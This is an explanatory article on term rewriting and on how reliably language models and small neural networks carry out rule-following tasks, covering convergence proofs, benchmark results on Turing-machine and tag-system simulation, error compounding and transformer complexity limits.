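# Generality and reliability in neural systems for term rewriting and other structured reasoning

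## Term rewriting, and what generality and reliability mean

Term rewriting is a method of computation in which a program repeatedly replaces parts of an expression with something equivalent until no replacement is possible. School arithmetic works this way, and so do parts of compilers, algebra software and theorem provers. For most of the method's history, people wrote the replacement rules by hand. Researchers have since tried to get neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples, to do term rewriting. Some of these networks are language models trained on text of every kind, and others are small networks trained on a single class of formulas. They differ in generality, the range of problems a system can handle without a redesign, and in reliability, how dependably it gets every instance right, including instances larger than any in its training.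 Rewriting is well suited to studying reliability because each problem has one right answer, and a single wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

### Terms, rules and normal forms

A term is an expression built from symbols, such as (12+(3-(4+5))). A rewrite rule is a pair of terms, l → r, with the instruction that r may replace l wherever l appears. Given the rule 4+5 → 9 and similar rules for other pairs of numbers, the example reaches its answer in three steps:

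(12+(3-(4+5))) → (12+(3-9)) → (12+(-6)) → 6

At the start, only 4+5 can be computed, because the minus sign and the outer plus sign each still have a formula as an argument. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025), in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, call a formula like this, whose arguments are all plain values, a leaf formula. The final 6 is a normal form, a term to which no rule applies.

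Many rules contain variables. To apply x+0 → x, a program looks for a part of the term that equals the left-hand side for some value of x. In ((7×2)+0), that value is (7×2), and the whole term becomes (7×2). The search is called matching, and the choice of values is called a substitution. The lecture notes *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) give the general definition, in which C[σl] rewrites to C[σr] for any rule l → r, any substitution σ and any surrounding term C with a hole in it. Every variable in r must also occur in l, so that a match fully determines the replacement. Because the definition allows any substitution and any surrounding term, the two rules x+0 → x and x+S(y) → S(x+y) are enough to add any two natural numbers, written as 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so on.

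### Termination and confluence

A set of rules may lead from one term to several answers, or to none. Termination and confluence together prevent this. A system terminates if no term allows an infinite sequence of steps. It is confluent if any two sequences of steps from the same term can be extended to reach a common term. A system with both properties is called convergent, and every term in it has exactly one normal form.

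The expression ((1+2)×(3+4)) has two leaf formulas. A program that starts on the left passes through (3×(3+4)) and (3×7) to reach 21. One that starts on the right passes through ((1+2)×7) and (3×7) and also reaches 21. In a system with only the rules a → b and a → c, however, the result of rewriting a depends on which rule the program tries first. No rule applies to b or c, so the system terminates, but it is not confluent because a has two normal forms.

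Termination is easy to prove for arithmetic. Each rule replaces a leaf formula, which contains one operator, with a number, which contains none, so every step lowers the operator count by one. Rewriting a formula with n operators therefore takes at most n steps, in any order. It takes exactly n, because as long as any operator remains, a rule applies to an innermost one. Goguen's textbook *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) generalizes the argument by assigning each term a whole-number weight that falls at every step. Finding suitable weights can take ingenuity. For example, the rule x×(y+z) → (x×y)+(x×z), which multiplies out brackets, terminates, but counting operators cannot prove this because each application adds one.

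Confluence can be hard to check directly because the two sequences may be of any length. For terminating systems, Newman's lemma (1942) reduces the check to single steps: a terminating system is confluent if it is *locally* confluent, meaning that whenever single steps lead from a to b and from a to c, b and c can both reach a common term. The proof is by induction along the rewriting steps. Suppose one sequence steps from a to b and continues to b′, and another steps from a to c and continues to c′. By local confluence, b and c can both reach some term d. By the induction hypothesis for b, b′ and d can both reach some term e. Since c can reach e through d, the induction hypothesis for c gives a term that both e and c′ can reach, and b′ can reach it through e.

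Local confluence holds almost trivially in arithmetic, because two different leaf formulas in a term never overlap. Computing one leaves the other unchanged, so computing both gives the same term in either order. Since termination has already been proved, arithmetic is convergent by Newman's lemma.

The lemma needs termination. Amadio's counterexample uses the natural numbers and two end points, a and b. Every number i can step to i+1, every even number can also step to a, and every odd number can also step to b. After any two different single steps from the same number, further steps can still lead to a common result. For example, 0 can step to a or to 1, and 1 can reach a through 2. But 0 can also reach b through 1, and a and b can never meet because neither can step any further.

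No program can decide termination for every rewriting system. As Amadio notes, any Turing machine can be encoded as a rewriting system, so such a program would also decide the halting problem, which is impossible. Confluence is also undecidable in general. In practice, automatic tools settle many cases. In the experiments of *Semantic Path Orders are Generalized Weighted Path Orders* (2026), the prover AProVE established termination for 1036 systems and NaTT for 888, with a time limit of one minute. However, only the authors' own tool solved a problem that the paper's first author devised for the 2026 Termination Competition.

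### What a hand-written rewriter guarantees, and what it costs

If each rule preserves meaning, as 4+5 → 9 does, then so does every chain of steps. If the system is also convergent, the program returns the one correct normal form for a term of any size, given enough time and memory. This guarantee follows from the properties of the rules and doesn't depend on test scores.

People still have to write the rules and check them. Newcomb (2021), in *Augmenting and Synthesizing Term Rewriting Systems for Use in Compilers*, examined the simplifier in the compiler for Halide, a programming language for image processing. The simplifier had almost a thousand hand-written rules, had been in production for more than a year, and had undergone unit tests and fuzz tests (tests on randomly generated inputs). Newcomb translated each rule into a query for Z3, an automatic solver. Z3 could not verify about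 12% of the rules, which needed manual proofs in the proof assistant Coq. Four rules were wrong. Eight others did not fit the ordering that Newcomb had devised to prove termination, and could have led to endless loops. When Halide's developers later changed the meaning of division by zero from undefined to zero, 44 rules became incorrect.

Incorrect rules are often nearly right. For example, x/x → 1 fails only when x is zero. Pal, Saiki and colleagues (2026), in *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, warn that one incorrect rule can compromise an entire system. They also asked three language models to write rules for Halide's expression language. The models produced 977 candidates, and a solver found 36 of them unsound. That error rate is low for a draft but far too high for a rule set in use, so rules that take less work to write still have to be checked. Some projects build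 in this checking from the start. *Verifying term graph optimizations using Isabelle/HOL* (2022) describes a system for the GraalVM compiler in which each new rule automatically generates two proof obligations, one for termination and one for preserved meaning.

The guarantee can also be narrower than the ideal case. Halide's simplifier applies its rules in a fixed order, so the same input gives the same output. A proof that its rules are correct guarantees that the output is equivalent to the input, but not that it is the simplest form. The simplifier leaves some expressions less simple than they could be, because no program can decide every question about integers.

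### Four test tasks

Petruzzellis and colleagues use four families of formulas to test neural systems.

| Task | What the terms contain | Example | Normal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | AND, OR and NOT over True, False and single letters | (((p OR False) AND True) OR ((q AND False) AND r)) | p |
| ListOps | minimum (MIN), maximum (MAX) and sum modulo 10 (SM) over single digits | [MIN [SM 5 4] [MIN 3 9]] | 3 |
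| Arithmetic | sums, differences and products of two integers from -99 to 99, modulo 100 | ((15+5)×7) | 40 |
| Algebra | sums and differences of two monomials in the same letters, with coefficients modulo 100 | ((3ab+5ab)-2ab) | 6ab |

ListOps is the oldest of them. Nangia and Bowman introduced it in 2018 to test whether networks could work out the structure of nested expressions. The version here omits the median, one of the original operations. The arithmetic and algebra problems use numbers modulo 100, so larger problems have deeper formulas but not longer numbers.

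The usual measure of difficulty is the nesting level, which is how deeply formulas are nested inside one another. The logic example has level 3. Its outermost OR joins two chains of two operators each, so it has five operators and takes five steps. A formula of this shape with n levels has 2n−1 operators, so the deepest logic formulas in the tests, at level 12, take 23 steps. In all four tasks the rules apply only to leaf formulas and each step removes one operator, so all four systems are convergent by the same argument as for arithmetic.

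### Three grades of reliability

The easiest kind of reliability to show is accuracy on new formulas of the same size and shape as the training examples. A network can achieve this by learning regularities that happen to hold for short formulas but fail for long ones.

Accuracy on larger inputs is a harder test. Petruzzellis and colleagues trained their networks on formulas of levels 1 to 3 and tested them up to level 6, or level 12 for logic. The deeper formulas are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training examples, so a high score on them is much better evidence that a network has learned the rules. The score still comes from a limited sample. These tests used 100 formulas per level, and a system that is right only 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on that many. A perfect score at level 12 also does not show how the system would perform at level 13.

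Proof is the highest grade, and the only one that is a guarantee. It may cover a whole system, like the argument that arithmetic is convergent, or a single answer, as when a proof checker (a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows) accepts the proof of one theorem. Testing can fall far short of proof. In the Halide simplifier, four wrong rules survived a year of use and random testing. But a proof holds only for a stated definition of what the symbols mean. When Halide's definition of division changed, the old proofs no longer covered the affected rules.

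### How errors compound

For a system without a proof of correctness, reliability depends heavily on per-step accuracy p, the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were. If p is the same at every step, the probability of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. At p = 0.99, the system gets a three-step formula right 97% of the time, a 23-step formula 79% of the time, and a 196-step formula about 14% of the time. To get all 196 steps right in 99 cases out of 100, it needs a per-step accuracy of about 0.99995, or roughly one error in 20,000 steps.

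Because p is the accuracy of a step given that the earlier steps were right, the formula holds even if errors are not independent. It does require p to be constant, which is seldom true in practice. The first steps of a rewriting problem involve the longest terms and may well be the hardest. If so, a value of p measured on short formulas will be too high for long ones. Averaging p over problems of unequal difficulty has the opposite effect and makes the predicted success rate too low. Suppose a network never errs on half of the formulas in a test set and has a per-step accuracy of 0.98 on the other half. The average is 0.99, but the success rate over 196 steps is about 51%, not the 14% that the formula gives.

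A wrong step can also still lead to the right answer. In [MIN 2 [MAX 5 7]], a program that mistakenly evaluates [MAX 5 7] as 5 still returns 2, so the share of right answers can exceed the share of flawless derivations. And if a system can correct its own mistakes, pⁿ no longer describes its accuracy. The calculation is best read as a warning that a good score on single steps implies little about performance on long problems.

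### Range against guarantees

The dispute over whether neural networks can follow rules systematically is much older than language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were poor models of the mind, an argument that Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) present as a dilemma in *From Frege to ChatGPT*. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A symbolic system has this systematicity because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules. In a network, Fodor and Pylyshyn held, the two abilities are separate, and training could produce one without the other. If a network were systematic, they added, it would merely be implementing a symbolic system. David Chalmers replied in 1993 that their argument would also rule out networks that implement symbolic systems, which both sides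 agreed were possible. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, judge the remaining gap between networks and people to be "smaller than ever before", though a misspelling or a change of tone can still alter a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In term rewriting, systematicity is the part of Amadio's definition that allows *any* surrounding term and *any* substitution, so a system that can reduce 4+5 in one formula can reduce it in every other. Unlike a set of rules, which has this property by definition, a network has to acquire it from its training or its design.

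Rule-based systems trade generality for reliability. Rewriting as a formalism can express any computation, but each rule set covers only what people wrote into it. Petruzzellis (2024), in *Algorithmic reasoning in large language models and neuro-symbolic architectures*, makes the same point about early symbolic AI, which worked only in the domains people had programmed it for and took a lot of labour to adopt and maintain.

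Petruzzellis and colleagues claim that there is a similar trade-off among neural systems. They write that large language models can attempt a wide range of tasks but "lack the specialized focus needed to provide strong guarantees" on structured problems such as rewriting. Small transformers (the type of network that also underlies language models) designed for such problems generalise more dependably but handle only a limited set of tasks. Petruzzellis and colleagues place their own system, which runs small trained networks inside a fixed rewriting loop, between the two.

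The claim that general models make more mistakes on deeply nested formulas rests on tests of GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, and newer models could overturn it. Higher scores would not overturn the claim that general models lack guarantees, because no test score can prove that a model will always be correct. A small network built for one task also has no guarantee until someone proves something about the network itself. Convergence ensures the right answer only if every step is correct, and a network that has learned its steps from examples has only a measured per-step accuracy.

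## Language models carrying out rules one step at a time

A user can have a general language model rewrite a term by describing the rules and the starting term in a prompt and having the model write out the steps. The reliability of this method depends mainly on how many steps the model can take before its first mistake.

### Nested formulas in 2024

Early tests used formulas like those in the four tasks above. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024), in *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 formulas with two to four nesting levels and up to four operands per operation. They compared seven ways of prompting it, four of which appear here with accuracy averaged over all sizes of formula:

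| Prompt | ListOps | Arithmetic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33% | 4% | 10% |
| Three solved examples, without steps | 46% | 8% | 19% |
| Request to think step by step | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Same request five times, most frequent answer taken | 79% | 58% | 52% |

GPT-4 improved most when it wrote a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. In arithmetic, it went from solving almost none of the formulas to solving about half. But most of the improvement came on simple formulas, and no prompting method solved deeply nested ones with three or more operands per operation.

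Larger models had a similar limit. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024), in *Assessing the Emergent Symbolic Reasoning Abilities of Llama Large Language Models*, tested Meta's Llama 2 at three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with two versions fine-tuned (trained further) on mathematics. Size and fine-tuning helped mostly at nesting levels 1 and 2. At level 4, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the originals, and in the hardest arithmetic extra size made almost no difference. Some failures had little to do with nesting, since even when a single operation had a negative result, most errors came from taking that result modulo 100. Scores on these formulas therefore depend on both applying the rules in order and doing the arithmetic.

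### A Turing machine step as a string substitution

Simulating a Turing machine requires no arithmetic, so it tests rule-following more directly. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a current state. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies which symbol to write, which state comes next and whether the head moves left or right. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) asked four language models to follow such tables one transition at a time.

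A single string records the machine's tape, state and head position, with the state written just to the left of the symbol under the head. In `_Q0S1S1S0S0S1S1S0S0_`, the machine is in state Q0 and the head is on the first S1. The underscores are blanks. A transition changes only the state and the symbols next to it, so one substitution can carry out the transition. If a machine in state Qx reads Sv, writes Sw, moves right and enters state Qy, then QxSv becomes SwQy. If it moves left instead, past a symbol Su, then SuQxSv becomes QySuSw.

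This makes the machine a rewriting system, with the tape as the term and the halted tape as the normal form. The system is confluent because the tape contains only one state and the table has only one line for each combination of state and symbol, so there is never more than one possible step. Termination is not guaranteed, so Lima and colleagues chose machines that halt after a known number of transitions.

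The example machine, INVERT, swaps S0 and S1 everywhere to the right of the head. Its table has three lines. In state Q0, the machine replaces S0 with S1, or S1 with S0, and moves right. When it reaches a blank, it enters the halting state Q1.

The prompt splits each transition into seven small steps and asks the model to explain each one. For the first transition of INVERT, the model should:

1. copy the state, Q0;
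2. copy the symbol to its right, S1;
3. copy the symbol to its left, a blank;
4. find the table line for Q0 and S1, and copy the new state Q0, the new symbol S0 and the direction, right;
5. write down the string to replace, Q0S1;
6. write down the replacement, S0Q0;
7. make the substitution.

The result is `_S0Q0S1S0S0S1S1S0S0_`, which is what GPT-5.4 produced. After eight such transitions and a ninth at the blank, INVERT halts.

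### How far the models got

Lima and colleagues generated 116 random machines with 2, 4 or 8 states and starting tapes of 8 to 64 symbols. The machines halt after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each ran every machine twice, once with the full conversation so far in the prompt and once with only the instructions and the current tape, for a total of 928 runs. A program checked the tape after each transition and stopped the run at the first error.

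Every model's accuracy fell sharply after about 20 transitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro with full history did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from transition 60 onwards. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, both with full history, completed any runs of 128 transitions. Longer tapes also lowered scores, though less than longer runs did.

By the paper's own formula, the 25% accuracy at transition 60 is the share of runs with no error up to that point, among machines that run at least that long. The paper's introduction instead describes it as the model predicting a correct transition only about a quarter of the time. There are 44 such machines, so at most ten runs reached transition 60 without an error. If the error rate was constant, a 25% chance of completing 60 transitions without an error corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 97.7%. A model that was right only a quarter of the time would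 have almost no chance of getting even five transitions in a row right, let alone the 68 between transition 60 and the end of the longest runs.

The experiment cost about $372 at June 2026 prices. More than half of that paid for Gemini 2.5 Pro with full history, at $1.71 per run. The models' APIs keep no memory between calls, so the software must resend the entire conversation at every transition, and the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of transitions. Lima and colleagues' software also includes a Turing machine simulator that does the same work without a language model.

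These results are closer to a lower limit on what language models can do than to an upper one. Lima and colleagues fixed the randomness settings but left everything else at its default, including how much hidden reasoning each model did before answering. The token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models process) suggest that the amount of reasoning mattered. With trimmed history, every call has an input of similar length, so the ratio of output to input tokens shows roughly how much a model wrote per transition. The ratio was about 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5.4, which probably did little or no hidden reasoning. The amount of writing doesn't fully explain the results, though, since DeepSeek V4 Pro had a ratio of 3.7 and did not match Gemini's best results.

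The models also had no tools, although *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes computing the MD5 hash through 196 dependent tool calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about a year old at the time of the experiment, and models stronger than any of the four were available by November 2026.

### Tag systems

Gemini 2.5 Pro had also come first in an earlier test, TMBench, based on a different kind of string rewriting. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which uses the tag systems of the logician Emil Post. A tag system works on a queue of symbols. At each step it looks up the first symbol, adds the corresponding string to the end of the queue and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. Tag systems that delete two or more symbols per step can express any computation.

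In one example from the benchmark, the system starts from BAEEC, deletes two symbols per step and has the rules A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D. The first symbol is B, so the system appends D to the end and deletes BA from the front, which leaves EECD. The first symbol is now E, so it appends another D and deletes EE, which leaves CDD. The system halts after 18 steps, when only D remains.

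The main test runs each of 100 tag systems for at most 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every step right in 94% of them, followed by Grok 3 with 86%, DeepSeek-V3 with 82%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69% and GPT-4.1 with 26%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 45%, well below DeepSeek-V3, which does not write out long reasoning first. A default limit of 16,384 tokens may have cut some of R1's answers short.

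A 94% success rate over 30 steps corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 99.8%, much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97.7% on Turing machines. The two tests differ in prompts and formats as well as rules, so the gap is weak evidence about which system is harder to simulate. But it does show that a model has no single per-step accuracy for every set of rules.

Wu and colleagues varied the test in two ways that bear on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had learned the procedure itself. The model stayed accurate when they replaced the letters with numerals, Greek letters or special characters, as a system that applies rules to arbitrary symbols should. But when they increased the number of deletions per step and kept the procedure the same, its success rate was stable only up to nine deletions, then declined and approached zero beyond 15.

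Wu and colleagues also ran Gemini for up to 1,000 steps on ten tag systems. The first error in each run came between step 16 and step 683. If the error rate from the 30-step test had stayed constant, about a quarter of the runs should have passed step 683 without an error. None did, which is weak evidence that errors became more frequent later in the runs.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A constant per-step error rate can be a fair approximation over a few dozen steps. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three tasks of 5 to 50 steps, and on two of the tasks a constant rate explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fitted per-step accuracy was 98.7% for updating seven variables, 92.9% for rearranging a small grid and 86.3% for tracking alliances and rivalries. Across the benchmark, 14.5%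 of correct final answers came from steps that contained an error.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that the error rate can rise during a run, even on a very easy task. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from -99 to 99. At every turn the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total, which requires no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. These models were tested without the "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

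Accuracy on individual turns also declined. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors alone don't explain the decline. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history was error-free, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely continuations of a text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models coped better with long histories, but they were no less sensitive to the errors in them.

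Thinking mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had made them less likely to continue a pattern. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn more independently.

Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With thinking, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% success, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 additions. Addition is an easier task, however, because a model can group the numbers in any order, whereas each transition of a Turing machine depends on the one before. The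 models also ranked differently on Turing machines and tag systems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro leading on both.

Removing older turns from the prompt improved accuracy in this task, but Lima and colleagues found that trimming the history made results worse. The two findings are compatible because Lima and colleagues stopped each run at its first error, so their full histories contained only correct transitions, which they suspect served as worked examples. A history with mistakes can mislead a model, and without a checker there is no sure way to tell whether a history contains any. Asking models to recheck earlier answers did not solve the problem in Sinha and colleagues' tests. The checks used up space in the prompt and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

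### Which part of a step fails

In Sinha and colleagues' task, looking up a number and adding two numbers were nearly error-free on their own, but maintaining the total was less reliable. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated the parts of a task more finely. At each of 400 steps, Qwen3-8B, running without thinking mode, received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to increase a counter by one, copy the code in capitals and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

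In 20 runs, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps, but errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change. A single overall score would not have shown this difference.

Serval then raised one counter value in the history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value. When a reminder of the correct value came before every later record, the counter recovered within two steps. In a separate test with irrelevant text at every step, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. A single reminder after the first mistake often had no effect or only a temporary one.

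The reminders worked because Serval's program already had the right value, and a model working alone has no such source. The experiment covers only one small model and a trivial counter, so the exact pattern may not hold for other models or tasks.

Fine-tuned models that search for a solution show a related weakness. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to explore sequences of rule applications and label each resulting state as new or already visited. About 92% of first errors occurred at steps that required this label. Errors in choosing which state to explore next were rare, at about one in 10,000. Simplifying a term in a convergent system doesn't require remembering earlier states, because the next step depends only on the current term, but the model still has to copy that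 term accurately at each step.

### Results on newer models

Many of the models in these experiments were no longer current by late 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes more recent evidence on leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models. Its benchmark, StateBench, has sequences of up to 64,000 updates and four levels of difficulty, which correspond to ways of changing variables in a program:

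- setting a variable once, as in x = 4;
- replacing its value with another fixed value;
- calculating the new value from the old one, as in x = x + 5;
- copying or swapping values between variables.

The leading models did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones their accuracy dropped steeply as the sequences grew longer, and it was close to zero on the hardest problems. Newer models therefore still lose accuracy with length, but where the drop begins depends on the kind of rule. In ListOps, for example, a long chain of MIN and MAX operations with fixed numbers is no harder in this classification than replacing one value with another. Repeated addition modulo 10, the SM operation, belongs to the third level, where even the leading models become unreliable.

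## Why a general language model comes with no guarantee

A guarantee needs an argument that covers untested inputs, however low the model's error rate. Such an argument is hard to make for a general language model, for several reasons. The network may have too few layers to compute the answer directly. If it writes out its steps, training may never find weights that carry them out correctly, even if such weights exist. The training examples may fit several rules that give different answers on longer inputs. The model also chooses its words partly at random, and nobody can tell from its weights which rule it follows.

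### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers. For every position in the text, each layer takes a weighted average of information from other positions, an operation called attention, and then does a small calculation for that position alone. Theorists study the limits of transformers by comparing them with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for every length n.

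The comparison turns on two classes of problems:

- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs, a polynomial number of gates and a depth proportional to log n.
- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve at a constant depth, however large n is. Their gates may have any number of inputs and can test whether at least k of them are 1.

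Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can do the counting.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers in one pass can compute only functions in TC0, provided that the number of bits in its internal values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This is because constant-depth threshold circuits can do the arithmetic inside a layer, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) restates the limit in logic by showing that every such transformer is equivalent to one fixed sentence of first-order logic with an added quantifier for "most positions". Transformers are efficient to train at scale because they process all positions at once, but Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this parallelism also causes the limit. Any equally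 parallel architecture would probably have similar limits.

In 1987 Samuel Buss proved that evaluating nested formulas built from AND, OR, NOT, True and False is complete for NC1, which means that the problem is in NC1 and that a very simple procedure can translate every other NC1 problem into it. A transformer that evaluated all such formulas in one pass would therefore place all of NC1 in TC0. If the two classes differ, no choice of weights lets a transformer evaluate all these formulas in one pass.

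As of late November 2026, no proof that TC0 and NC1 differ was known. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), from June, calls strong lower bounds against general TC0 circuits a central open problem. In October, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) still treated the separation as a conjecture in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. AI systems were settling long-standing questions in the field at the time, so this could have changed quickly. But no separation of TC0 and NC1 appears among the titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of OpenAI's results up to October 7. On November 25, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) described a wave of further results in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, including a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but did not mention a separation of TC0 and NC1.

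Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, though expectations in this field have been wrong before. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, but OpenAI has proved that it is 9/4.

On real hardware, the conclusion holds even without the conjecture. Processors store numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, however long the input is. According to the summary of earlier results in *LED* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, one-pass transformers with fixed precision compute only functions in AC0. This class is defined like TC0 but has only AND, OR and NOT gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. Since parity is in NC1, Buss's result puts formula evaluation outside AC0, so no transformer with fixed precision can evaluate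 Boolean formulas of every size in one pass.

This is a firm limit, but it explains little about the errors that models make in practice. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the limit applies only to large enough inputs, and the theorem does not specify the size at which failures begin, which could be very large. A balanced formula of a million tokens, with two arguments per operation, has only about 18 nesting levels. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers, so in principle it could use four layers for each level. Yet in Petruzzellis and colleagues' tests, model size made almost no difference on the hardest arithmetic formulas, which had far fewer levels.

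Deep nesting doesn't always require deep computation, either. In the chain ((((True OR False) AND False) OR False) AND True), each step combines the running result with a constant. AND False always gives False and OR True always gives True, while AND True and OR False change nothing. The outermost AND False or OR True therefore determines the answer, which here is False, and a network could find it in one look-up however long the chain is. If the chain also contains NOTs, the network also has to compute whether the number of NOTs outside that point is odd or even, which is the parity problem again and is within TC0.

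Conversely, some problems without nesting are as hard as formula evaluation. Altabaa and colleagues give the example of combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects, which is also NC1-complete. Repeatedly swapping values among five variables, the kind of update found at StateBench's hardest level, is the same problem.

### What writing out the steps adds

A model that writes a chain of thought makes one pass for each token it writes, and each pass takes the earlier tokens as input. The total depth of the computation therefore grows with the length of the text.

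A very short chain doesn't help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves this for chains whose length is proportional to log n. Suppose a model writes c·log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of size V. There are V^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ V) possible texts, which is polynomial in n, so a circuit can include a separate copy of the checking machinery for each one. Working in parallel, each copy tests whether the model would have written its text, and the circuit accepts if any text passes and leads to acceptance. This adds at most two layers of gates, so the problem stays in TC0.

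Longer chains remove the limit, because a model that writes out one rewriting step per operator has as many passes as the task requires. With chains of unlimited length, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that suitable weights exist for any computation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the proof by Pérez and colleagues, in which the transformer carries out one step of a Turing machine with each output. The output encodes the state, the written symbol and the movement of the head.

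The existing proofs, however, relied on hard attention, in which a position attends only to the best-matching positions. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, making it difficult to locate the machine's head. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating counter machines instead. A counter machine has no tape. Its instructions raise, lower or test for zero a few whole-number counters, which is enough for any computation. If the model writes one token for each instruction it carries out, the number of times each token has appeared determines the value of every counter. Softmax attention can compare these counts by averaging over the text.

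To work on arbitrary inputs, the construction also needs information about the relative positions of tokens. Jiang and colleagues show that without it, these counting programs cannot even recognise palindromes. The construction is also impractical for computation, since counter machines can take exponentially more steps than a Turing machine on the same task.

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Transformers can express parity, for example, but when Altabaa and colleagues trained small ones to compute it in one pass, the networks failed even on their own training data. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training sample was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs, although only 256 such strings exist. In another of their tasks, small transformers had to say whether a graph contains a given edge. They failed to learn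 this from the final answers alone, but the same architecture could learn it when the training data labelled every edge, so the original failure came from training.

Written steps help large models but do not make them reliable on every task. Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained models similar tasks with up to 128 items. Without reasoning, the models succeeded reliably only on two tasks that amount to finding a single item in a list. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at full size. The exceptions included binary addition, which a hand-written program does perfectly, and bracket matching, where the unusual answer format probably caused the errors.

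### Which rule the examples pick out

Even if training finds weights that fit every example, the examples may fit more than one rule. The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated this with a toy language, which Russin and colleagues discuss. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 possible sentences. One speaker might understand them by combining the meanings of the 20 words, while another might have learned 100 separate meanings. Testing the two speakers on these sentences would not distinguish them. The difference appears only when someone introduces a new name in one sentence and asks about it in another.

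A network trained on nested arithmetic formulas of levels 1 to 3 could fit every example by evaluating the whole formula, or by evaluating only the three outermost levels and treating anything deeper as 0. The two rules give the same answers throughout the training range, so more examples from that range would not distinguish them, but they give different answers at level 4. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others.

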